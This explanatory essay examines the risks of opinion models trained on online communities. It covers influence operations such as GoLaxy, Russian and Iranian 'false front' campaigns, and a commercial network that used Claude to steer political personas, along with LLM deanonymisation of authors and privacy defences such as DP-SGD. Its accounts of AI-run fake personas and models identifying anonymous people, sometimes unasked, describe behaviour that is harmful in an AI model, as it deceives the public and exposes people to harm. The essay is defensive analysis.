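The 87% also comes from samples in which half the people had commented in r/conspiracy. Suppose instead that 5% of a forum's users have done so, and that the classifier errs equally often on both groups. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged person really belongs to the 5% is

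$$P(\text{engaged} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.87 \times 0.05}{0.87 \times 0.05 + 0.13 \times 0.95} \approx 0.26$$

Among 1,000 users, the classifier would flag about 44 people correctly and 124 wrongly. An employer, a government or an angry crowd that acted on the list would mostly punish people who had never taken part. The share of people wrongly flagged grows as the opinion gets rarer, and minorities and dissenters are rare by definition. A reviewer should therefore ask for the error rate at the group's real frequency rather than in a balanced test.

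In the 2025 Zurich experiment, researchers used AI to profile members of a community and then approached them under false identities. They were not trying to hurt anyone, but targeted abuse would need the same kind of profiling. They did the profiling with an ordinary language model and used an opinion model only to write some of the comments. According to the moderators, one comment accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. The archive does not show whether the opinion model wrote it.

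A builder's main concern is a model of people who have reason to hide, such as supporters of a banned party or members of a support group for an illness. Most of them will not have said openly what the model could help someone infer, and if exposed they could lose their job or their safety. Even an inaccurate model of such a group is dangerous if its user does not mind hurting the wrong people.

### Distrust, silence and false accounts of a group

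Some of the damage begins when members learn or suspect that a model is among them. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView described their forum as "a decidedly human space" and argued that experiments of this kind harm communities as well as individuals. A forum where people discuss rape or illness depends on members believing one another. After members discover that one survivor was invented, they may question whether other survivors on the forum are real people.

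The size of this effect is unknown. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed what the accounts wrote, not what happened to the forum afterwards. A follow-up could measure how often members posted about personal experiences and how often they accused each other of being bots, before and after the disclosure. It could then compare any changes with those in a similar forum that had no such incident.

Fear of being profiled can silence people in a similar way. Chu and colleagues warn that members of mental-health communities who expect surveillance may censor themselves or leave, for instance because they fear unwanted intervention. They present this chilling effect as a risk and did not measure it. Because the effect depends on what members believe about the model, an inaccurate model, or just the announcement of one, could cause it. Members with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave first, and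 anyone who leaves loses the support they came for.

If worried members stop posting, their absence would also distort the model's description of the group. The next version would be trained on posts from those who remain, who may be the boldest or the least vulnerable.

A false account of what a group thinks can hurt its members even when nobody intends it. Chu and colleagues gave their models a screening questionnaire for eating disorders, collected 50 answers to each question, and took the majority answer as the community's. On body-image concerns, the group that promotes eating disorders scored 45.0, the keto group 33.3 and the group that opposes eating disorders 13.3. They concluded that the keto community may be a gateway to eating disorders.

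The researchers did not screen any community members to check the scores. The ranking looks plausible at both ends, but that does not make the keto group's score correct. A majority vote also hides every member who would have answered differently. The paper warns that a community-level diagnosis could lead to unjust bans and inevitably leaves out minorities within the group. A platform that restricted the keto group on this evidence would punish its members for answers that a model gave on their behalf.

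People can use impersonation to create the same kind of falsehood deliberately. The invented Black opponent of Black Lives Matter could mislead readers without winning a delta, because those who believed he was real had one more reason to think that Black people oppose the movement. A few such comments could make a rare view look common, or make a group seem divided when it isn't.

Fake members' comments can also end up in the data researchers use to build opinion models. The moderators left the comments from the remaining accounts online so that users could read them in context. Unless researchers remove these comments, a model trained on the forum's posts from those months will learn partly from what other models invented about the community.

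## Comparing the risk with documented influence operations

No publicly known influence operation has used a language model trained to reproduce a community's opinions. Propagandists have used AI to profile people, invent online characters, write and translate posts, and draft reports to their superiors. The closest match to the scenario that model builders fear comes from the leaked files of GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The files describe a plan to simulate the preferences and language of its target audiences, but nobody has shown that the company carried it out.

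The known cases still help a reviewer judge where propagandists succeed and where they get stuck. An opinion model adds risk only if it removes an obstacle they face.

### Cambridge Analytica

People have overestimated political profiling before. Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy, worked on the 2016 presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump. It obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz that most of them had never taken. It told clients it could infer voters' personalities and choose advertisements that would persuade them.

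Elizabeth Denham, then Britain's information commissioner, investigated the firm and reported to Parliament in 2020 that it had mostly used widely available methods and that some of its staff worried that its marketing did not match its work. The firm did misuse data, but nobody has shown that the profiles changed the result of an election, and later experiments with personality-matched advertisements found only small effects. Much of the evidence on GoLaxy also comes from a company's descriptions of its own product.

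### What the GoLaxy files contain

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, a link to a set of documents in Mandarin. He ran parts of them through a language model, then asked Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin, to assess them, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Benson was sceptical at first. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked the 399 pages, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Goldstein and Benson later made them public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Most of the files are undated, and most of the dates given are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so the documents are a poor guide to what GoLaxy could do with today's models.

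A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the client list in the files includes China's internet regulator, its Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. Former American officials told The New York Times that US spy agencies had information confirming the firm's work for Chinese intelligence. However, Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls GoLaxy. The firm also has many competitors. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a large Chinese industry that monitors and manages public opinion, partly through fake social media activity.

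The files describe the collection of 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, along with four million posts from X, 10,000 from Facebook and more from Weibo. The data on Taiwan also includes about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every inhabitant, according to The Online Citizen, which draws on an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab. The database also holds 170 detailed files on politicians and entries on 75 parties, more than 13,000 religious organisations and nearly 24,000 civic associations. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the company had also marked about 5,000 social media accounts as targets.

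Each party's entry records its attitude towards China, so users of the database can look up which politicians lead anti-China campaigns in a particular place. In another project, GoLaxy planned to collect at least 50,000 news articles and classify the people in them as hardliners, friends, swing figures or "objective", with at least 1,000 key people in each group. These labels describe stances, but the company attached them to named individuals, so it could look them up without a model that answers as a community would.

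The best-known counts of GoLaxy's profiles are for the United States. Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* quotes an essay by the two researchers that reports profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and over 2,000 other political figures and thought leaders. The New York Times reports 117 current and former members, with only Republicans among those listed, and adds 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The Online Citizen describes a dashboard with data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. These could be two separate lists, but since the number 117 appears in both, one account may have misread the files. It is not known how detailed the profiles are or what GoLaxy wanted them for.

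GoLaxy calls the product it built on this data the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. According to the company's pitch, the system tracks political debate, identifies influential people, writes material for chosen audiences in several styles, and publishes it through hundreds of automated accounts that staff control from one dashboard. The researchers say AI personas would then talk with their targets, adapting what they say to each person's values, beliefs and emotional vulnerabilities. Experiments have found that tailoring messages to individuals adds little to a good general message.

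GoLaxy also planned something close to an opinion model. It wanted to simulate the preferences, thinking and language styles of target audiences, and to create at least 100 virtual characters who could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and English. If it had trained a model on an audience's own posts to do this, it would have built an opinion model for propaganda. But The Online Citizen describes only an outline of the project. The characters were also meant to act in ten scripted scenarios, which suggests they were designed to play set roles more than to predict how a community would react to something new.

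### What investigators have seen GoLaxy do

The promotional claims in the files go far beyond what anyone has observed. The table compares the main claims with the evidence reported by The New York Times and The Online Citizen.

| Activity | What the files claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Defending China's Covid lockdowns | Fake Facebook accounts spread Elon Musk's praise of the policy | Little apparent effect; public opposition later forced a change of policy |
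| Hong Kong's 2020 security law | Staff narrowed 180,000 Twitter accounts to about 3,000 key people and 100 opinion leaders, and promoted messages that played down dissent | No measured effect |
| Taiwan's January 2024 election | Staff tracked 634,448 items in one week and recommended messages to exploit divisions | Experts disagree about the effect; automatic targeting unconfirmed |
| AI personas | Hundreds of humanlike accounts post and reply automatically | Doublethink Lab attributes four accounts to the company |
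| United States | Profiles of politicians, influencers and journalists | No evidence of an influence operation there |

Doublethink Lab's attribution is the most direct link between the company and live accounts. Part of the evidence is that GoLaxy engineers, whose names and photographs appear in the files, followed or befriended two of the four accounts. That is reasonable evidence of who ran them, but the attribution covers only four accounts rather than hundreds.

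GoLaxy denies nearly all of this. It told The New York Times that it was not creating a bot network, had done no work related to Hong Kong or other elections, relied mainly on open data and was not affiliated with any government body. After the newspaper contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. The deletions make the denial less credible, but they are not evidence that the product worked.

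Goldstein and Benson wrote in 2025 that AI-driven propaganda of this kind was already "operational". The New York Times reviewed the same files but could not tell whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically, or whether the technology could do all that the company promised. The newspaper's more cautious reading fits the evidence better. The files strongly suggest that GoLaxy monitors opinion for the Chinese state, but the claim that GoPro had produced "certain political effects" comes from the company itself.

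In October and November 2026, before Taiwan's local elections, Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab searched for fake accounts with a tool that compares their wording and tone with those of human users. webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) reports that they found conventional fake accounts, AI-driven ones and mixtures of the two. They found no evidence of the highly targeted messaging that GoLaxy had explored.

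Many of these accounts began with posts about food, animals and celebrities. *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan* (Barnes, 2026) also mentions sexually suggestive images. Some accounts spent months gathering followers on Instagram before introducing politics on Threads. Some attacked the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) directly, while others appeared to support it but amplified pro-China accounts. People probably ran some of the accounts by hand, since those accounts posted during office hours.

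An opinion model would be most useful for the accounts that posed as government supporters, because they had to sound right to people who distrust Beijing. As far as anyone can tell, the operators did not use one. However, the search relies on comparing public posts, which would not reveal a persona that sends each target a different private message.

### Other campaigns aimed at Taiwan

Some operators make little effort to tailor their content. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026) summarises an investigation by BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter into more than 500 fake videos about DPP politicians, which used AI-forged pictures. The most widely shared one put the face of Shen Po-yang, a prominent critic of Beijing, on a man taking drugs. Another showed the president in a McDonald's uniform. The videos drew tens of millions of views from May 2025 onwards, more than half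 of them in the last four months before the vote. Many viewers may have recognised the videos as mockery, though.

*China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) offers a rare view of how an operator uses a model to adapt text to an audience. It describes part of an AI prompt left by mistake in an article on a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles. The operator deleted the line within two minutes, but it stayed in the editing history. The prompt asked for a short text for Taiwanese readers in the traditional characters they use, a very crude description of the audience that gave only nationality and script.

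Other operators do target communities. According to FPRI's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), China-linked accounts enter online circles of people who support Taiwan's two main opposition parties and spread stories about the governing DPP there first. In a survey, supporters of both opposition parties agreed with China-linked rumours more than DPP supporters did. The campaign may have contributed to this difference, but people who already dislike a government readily believe bad stories about it. The operators did not need a language model to choose their targets, because members of these circles make their loyalties obvious.

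### OpenAI's "false front" cases

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations, one Russian and one Iranian, whose operators hid behind people or organisations that looked independent. The evidence of how the operators used AI is unusually direct because OpenAI could examine their activity on ChatGPT.

The Russian operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They appear to have used an invented persona, Mia Clark, to control a "Social Research Center" that hired local researchers. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees apparently did not know whom they were working for and wrote much of the centre's material. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write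 reports to their superiors. They also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

The operators' greatest success came from impersonating an education authority in Peru. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they claimed to have tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, whose nationalist movement sided with the Nazis in the Second World War and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

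Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) states that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The Breakout Scale runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a story travels beyond the accounts that planted it. A story reaches Category 5 when a prominent person, such as a politician, repeats or responds to it. In an earlier case, OpenAI gave a Category 2 rating to activity on several platforms that few real people seemed to pick up. Even a high rating is not evidence of persuasion, because a prominent person can respond to a story without any of their followers changing their minds.

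The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write text that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets. He thinks they would have struggled to do this a few years earlier.

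OpenAI found that stories in established media appeared to reach more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts. It judged that both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, but "used AI to make some of the workflows easier". The Russian operators had also claimed credit for events they did not cause, so propagandists can exaggerate even in their private reports.

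The most successful deceptions in these cases relied on people's trust in an education authority or a journalist's byline, and ordinary ChatGPT wrote well enough for the purpose. A model of Polish nationalists might have predicted their anger about Bandera, but anyone who knows the history could have predicted it too.

### Other disclosures by AI companies

Several other operations also used personas. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that posed as Americans from varied backgrounds and criticised American data centres. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that some posed as Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators chose the personas and had ChatGPT write in the personas' names. They also had it tidy lists of usernames and write code to automate logging in. OpenAI's *Disrupting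 a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives another example of fake experts, in which Russian accounts promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

In a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, AI had a larger role in choosing whom to approach. A commercial operation used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post, based on the politics that the operators had given the persona. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Of the disclosed uses, this one most resembles the use of an opinion model, because Claude had to judge what someone with a given outlook would do. However, Claude worked from descriptions of invented people, and there is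 no sign that the operation used a model trained on a community's posts.

More recent cases involve planning as well as writing. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) cites Anthropic's September 2026 report on Iran's state propagandists, who had Claude write a doctrine for their influence work and help prepare the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to write articles. A model that helps write doctrine could shape a whole campaign, but choosing a strategy is different from predicting what a particular community will believe.

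### Whether the campaigns change opinion

DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion. The evidence supports treating quantity and quality separately. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report from the investigation firm Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found faster production on a larger scale rather than the more sophisticated operations that researchers had expected from AI. They call the output "AI slop" in the subtitle.

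Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. AI made articles easier to produce, and the site published more of them on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The experiment can't measure whether the site persuaded more people in total, because that depends on how many people read the site, and participants were given the articles.

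The best-studied campaign predates generative AI. A 2023 study by Gregory Eady and colleagues combined a survey of American Twitter users with records of which posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency could have appeared in their feeds before the 2016 election. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. It covers one platform and can't rule out small effects, but it illustrates a common problem for propagandists, whose posts mostly reach people who already agree.

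An opinion model does not obviously solve that problem. It could help an operator write something that a less friendly community would accept, but the operator would still have to get the post in front of that community. GoLaxy's own files list a similar bottleneck, which is creating convincing fake accounts without being detected. The Russian and Iranian fronts got around the problem of reach by persuading real institutions to carry their stories.

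Election results rarely show whether an influence campaign worked. Doublethink Lab reported more Chinese interference around Taiwan's January 2024 election, but according to Taiwan News, the lab's analysts found it difficult to separate genuine opinion from manipulation. The DPP kept the presidency and lost its majority in parliament, which could have happened whether a campaign succeeded, failed or never took place. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a comparable group of voters whom the campaign did not reach.

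A campaign can also do damage without changing many opinions. The Peruvian deception led a politician to propose a ban, and the networks that the German Marshall Fund describes have harassed Chinese dissidents.

### How much the lack of a known case proves

If a propagandist used an opinion model, investigators would often miss it. OpenAI and Anthropic can examine how people use their own products, but not models run on a propagandist's own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese effort against critics in which the staff also ran AI models locally. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) warns that much suspicious activity, such as translating a text or building a website, could equally be innocent. Asking a model how a forum would react to a draft looks like market research, and it leaves no trace in the finished post.

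A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a share $p$ of all influence operations uses an opinion model, and investigators who examine such an operation notice the model with probability $d$. If they examine $n$ operations chosen at random, the chance that they find no opinion model at all is $(1 - pd)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that investigators examined 50 operations and found no opinion models. If they could detect every such model, it would be unlikely that more than 6% of operations used one. If they detected only one in five, that limit would rise to 30%. Real investigators also find careless operators more easily than careful ones, which weakens the inference further. The public record therefore supports the claim that opinion models are not a standard propaganda tool, but it does not show that nobody uses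 them.

Cost probably doesn't explain the absence of community models. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes a second Chinese company, Geedge Networks, whose researchers explored using language models to predict what individuals would do. They seem to have turned to simpler methods because of a shortage of advanced chips. Predicting the behaviour of whole populations person by person takes enormous computing power, whereas the MIT team trained its CommunityLM models on a gaming graphics card. Any organisation that can collect data as GoLaxy does could afford a community model. If it hasn't built one, it more likely sees little benefit or already gets what it wants from simpler profiling.

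Convincing evidence of use would be quite specific, such as a leaked model fine-tuned on one community's posts, or internal records in which staff compared a model's predicted reactions with real ones and chose messages accordingly. A slide that promises to simulate an audience is much weaker evidence, and so is a fake account with a believable biography.

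## Protecting the people whose posts trained the model

An opinion model can expose people even if no one uses it for propaganda. Its builder has copied the posts of thousands of people, sorted the writers into groups and trained a model that may repeat their sentences. The builder usually hasn't told them. The builder can reduce the risk when choosing what to collect, what to remove, how to train and what to keep. The choice of what to collect matters most, because posts that were never collected can't leak.

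### Collecting less

How much personal data a project needs depends largely on how the builder defines a community. Jiang and colleagues labelled 254,974 people as Democrats or Republicans, which required knowing which politicians each user followed. A model of a single subreddit needs only the comments posted there, without any record of members' party or activity elsewhere. Ghaffari and colleagues tried grouping users by all the forums they frequent, which gave communities whose members' writing was somewhat more alike and more distinct from that of other groups. But the extra data about individuals did not make the trained model's comments more recognisable than when each subreddit was its own community.

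Their pipeline still gathers a great deal about individuals. For each user, it counts comments by subreddit and records the first and last dates of activity. It also builds a map of who replied to whom, which had 3.66 million links in their trial. A builder who groups users by forum doesn't need the reply map and should not create it. One default does help. Before collecting anything, the pipeline excludes private forums and those with few subscribers, whose members are easier to single out.

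*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) argues that public posts still carry privacy risks, since even a list of the subreddits someone visits most can reveal their hobbies. Builders often defend collection on the grounds that the posts were public, but a dataset that follows users across forums connects details they shared separately. For example, a person may discuss depression in one forum and their home town in another, expecting nobody to link the two.

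### What removing names leaves exposed

Ghaffari and colleagues offer an anonymisation stage with three steps, which the user of the pipeline has to switch on.

| Step | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Replace usernames with codes | The username | The same code on all of a person's comments |
| Delete links | Addresses of personal websites and other profiles | Descriptions of the same things in words |
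| Delete personal names that a program detects | Names the program recognises | Names it misses, as well as jobs, places and illnesses |

The codes come from a keyed hash, a calculation that turns a username and a secret key into a fixed-length string. Without the key, an outsider can't work out which code belongs to which username. Anyone with the key can run a list of Reddit usernames through the same calculation and match the results to the codes, so publishing the key with the settings file removes the protection.

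Even if the key stays secret, someone can search for an unusual sentence from the dataset and find the username beside it, as long as the original comment is still on Reddit. Because the dataset gives all of that person's comments the same code, one successful search identifies the author of all of them. A builder can limit the damage by using a different key for each forum, or by deleting the codes when they are no longer needed, since a training example needs the name of the community but not of the reply's author.

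The combination of forums a person uses can also identify them. The trial covered 112 subreddits, which allow about 134 million combinations of five, and the dataset has only 301,429 users. People don't choose forums at random, so many will share a common combination, but a rare one may belong to a single person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the groups people had joined on a social network were often enough to identify them.

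Writing style can also help identify who wrote a post. *I Am No One* (2026) described authors by their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation, and found that five texts per author gave stable and distinctive descriptions. Rewriting every comment in neutral prose would hide these habits but also remove the slang that an opinion model is supposed to learn.

He and colleagues state that they used no personally identifying information and took precautions against re-identification, which means working out who wrote a text or record after names have been removed. They do not say what the precautions were. A reviewer should ask for a list of them and for the result of an attempt to identify the people who wrote the posts.

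### Inferring traits and finding authors

Language models have made both kinds of exposure easier. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B could infer someone's party from posts about other subjects. Their Reddit sample contained 1,992 people whose comments had been well received in either r/Conservative or r/democrats. GPT-4o scored 0.80 using comments from non-political forums, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It scored only 0.61 using a person's comments from a single forum, so most of its improvement over guessing came from combining several forums.

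These people were active partisans, in equal numbers from each side, and a moderate who rarely posts would be harder to classify. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do. Deleting the political posts from a dataset does not hide its members' politics. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested models that were given only a username on X and could look up the rest. Even on invented accounts with little history, they were about as accurate as earlier methods.

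Finding a particular author is harder, but Lermen and colleagues show that models can often do it. In one experiment, they split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, at least a year apart, and had models match each earlier set to one of 10,000 later ones. When tuned so that 99% of its guesses were right, the system matched about a third of the users. An older statistical method that used only the list of subreddits matched almost nobody, even when allowed more mistakes.

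In another experiment, models with web access tried to name 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News after the researchers had removed direct identifiers. They correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. All of these users had once linked their account to a LinkedIn profile, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

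People who write more are much easier to identify. When Lermen and colleagues matched users across film forums, they found 3.1% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of guesses correct. Model builders could therefore cap the number of posts they use from each person. The Republican half of the CommunityLM data averages 66 tweets per user, and the largest community in He and colleagues' data averages nearly 500. A cap would also stop the most prolific members from dominating how the model represents the community.

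Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how much removing names helps. They generated interviews based on the public details of real people and had several models try to identify the speakers. On 143 interviews, a standard program for masking names changed only 0.42% of the characters, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of the speakers. The result shows that ordinary phrases, such as a job described together with a project and a date, can identify someone without a name. The 85.3% figure is not an estimate for the general population, because at least one model had already identified every speaker in the sample before masking.

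Other edits worked better. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones lowered the models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%. Cutting the passages that a specially trained model marked as risky lowered it to 35.1% and removed 2.64% of the text. Such cuts should harm an opinion model less than they harm an interview archive, because a model can learn a forum's opinion of a politician without the detail that one member repairs church organs in a particular town.

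Failed attempts to identify someone can also hurt people. When the right name appeared in a model's search results but the model gave a different answer, that answer named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that models sometimes link records to real people even when nobody has asked them to. A builder who gives an AI agent a dataset to clean should therefore tell it not to look anyone up, and check the agent's search history afterwards.

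### Copied sentences

A model can reveal a post by repeating it, as the two models of Jiang and colleagues did in 65% and 70% of their completions of "X is the". These percentages don't distinguish a slogan that thousands of people have posted from a sentence that only one person wrote. The slogan doesn't identify anyone, but searching for the unique sentence can lead to its writer's account and everything else they have posted. The model may still produce a tweet after its writer deletes it.

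Jiang and colleagues advise builders who want less repetition to train for fewer epochs (passes through the training text) and to move away from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. They used ten epochs. Changing the decoding would probably have made little difference in their own case, because they describe generating 1,000 answers per phrase by random sampling.

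Training for fewer epochs may not be enough to prevent copying either. In a test of models that write computer code, *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) extracted 55% of the targeted training examples after one epoch and 61% after three, so most of the copying was already possible after one epoch. These figures don't carry over to tweets, because code contains many standard passages. Ghaffari and colleagues trained for one epoch, and none of their nine measures of the generated text checks for copying.

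Repeated text in the training data also increases memorisation, and social media is full of it. In He and colleagues' election dataset, about 80% of tweets are retweets or quote another tweet. *Merlin* (2026) cites research in which removing exact duplicates cut word-for-word memorisation roughly tenfold. It also cites a finding that near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact ones, so builders should remove copies that differ only in a word or an emoji too.

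If duplicates are removed, an opinion model may underestimate how widely the community shares a view, because a popular tweet appears only once in its training data. The builder can keep the repost counts in a separate table and use them to check the model's answers. Chu and colleagues instead dealt with copying after training, by discarding any generated tweet that closely resembled a real one. This filter works only while the builder controls the model, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out.

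### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in a single record, $M$ a training method that includes some randomness, and $S$ any set of models that it might produce. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every $S$,

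$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. Suppose that training without Maria's post has a 1% chance of producing a model that reveals something embarrassing about her. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.00001, including the post can raise that chance to at most 1.106%. If $\varepsilon$ is 5, the upper limit is more than 148%, so it doesn't restrict the chance at all.

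The usual method, called DP-SGD, works with the gradient of each training example, which is the adjustment to the model's parameters that would make that example more probable. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to their sum. Clipping limits the influence of an unusual post, and the noise hides much of the influence that is left.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested the method on four small open models. They placed 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, each between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the model produced it. The table shows how many repetitions it took to recover at least half of the addresses and numbers. It also gives the models' accuracy at judging how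 two sentences are logically related, where guessing gets about 33%.

| Model | Repetitions, ordinary training | Repetitions, clipping only | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | 87% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | 75% | 58% |
| VaultGemma-1B | over 50 | over 50 | 54% | 32% |

All 9,600 attempts to recover the details failed against DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 5$. This is much better protection than the method formally guarantees at that setting, although a stronger attack might still succeed. Clipping alone was unreliable, and for Gemma-3 it even raised the share of details recovered after 50 repetitions from 62% to 83%. DP-SGD severely reduced accuracy, and VaultGemma did no better than guessing. Nobody knows yet whether an opinion model would lose as much accuracy, so a builder who uses DP-SGD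 has to repeat the fidelity tests afterwards.

Noor and colleagues also found that common statistical measures of memorisation were poor at predicting which details they could extract. A builder should therefore test for leaks directly, by planting invented details in the training data and trying to extract them from the model.

A differential privacy guarantee covers one record, but a person usually contributes many. For $k$ records, $\varepsilon$ grows to $k\varepsilon$. If each tweet counts as a record and $\varepsilon$ is 5, someone with 66 tweets has an $\varepsilon$ of 330, which formally guarantees practically no protection. A builder can avoid this by treating all of a person's posts as a single record, but must then keep the codes that link those posts until training is over. Readers can't interpret a reported $\varepsilon$ unless they know whether it applies to a post or a person.

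Even perfect protection for each person would leave the group's opinion visible. Suppose a builder publishes the average stance of 10,000 members towards a politician, on a scale from −1 to 1. If one member switches from one extreme to the other, the average moves by 2/10,000, or 0.0002. Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$, noise of about that size is enough to hide the switch, so a true average of −0.300 will usually still appear as −0.300. Anyone who knows that Maria belongs to the community can guess what she thinks of the politician, even if she never posted about the subject. Differential privacy allows this by design, because the builder wants the model to learn the shared opinion.

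### Group privacy

The interest that remains is called group privacy. It is the interest that members share in what outsiders can learn about them as a group and what they do with it. (Mathematicians also use the term for the weaker guarantee that covers several records at once, which is a different matter.)

A model can harm people who are not in its data. Corso and colleagues could recognise people who comment in r/conspiracy from their language elsewhere, and this worked about as well on comments written before those people first posted there. Someone who has never joined a community may therefore resemble its members closely enough for a classifier to flag them. That person has no posts in the community to withdraw, and would not be asked for consent even if the builder asked every member.

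Individual rights also offer little protection against this kind of inference, because members who agree to take part reveal something about those who refuse. If one member out of 10,000 refuses, the model's account of the group barely changes, and refusal would have an effect only if many members did the same.

One objection to a group right is that many groups have no clear membership and nobody to speak for them. He and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to identify their 20 communities, and the members probably didn't know they belonged to them. It is hard to see who could exercise a right on behalf of people who share links to the same newspapers. Where a group does have leaders, they may use the right against their own dissenters or to stop journalists and researchers from examining the group, and a violent movement should not be able to block a study of its propaganda.

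These objections count against giving groups a legal veto, but much less against considering a group's interest before building a model. That interest is strongest where exposure is dangerous, as for members of a banned party or people with a stigmatised illness, and weakest for a governing party whose supporters campaign openly.

A builder can also measure how recognisable a group is. Corso and colleagues' classifiers were 87% accurate for r/conspiracy, 69% for r/MensRights and 60% for the general forum r/AskReddit. An easily recognised group needs more protection than one whose members write like everybody else. Corso's team warns against using such inferences to remove people's posts or accounts, and notes that misclassified people could suffer if they had no way to contest the label.

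### Data protection law and platform terms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about any identified or identifiable person. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft of proposed changes, restates the existing test for whether a person is identifiable, which considers all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. As those means improve, it becomes harder for posts to count as anonymous. If someone can use a model to look for a post's author for a few dollars, a builder can hardly call posts anonymous just because a program has removed the names.

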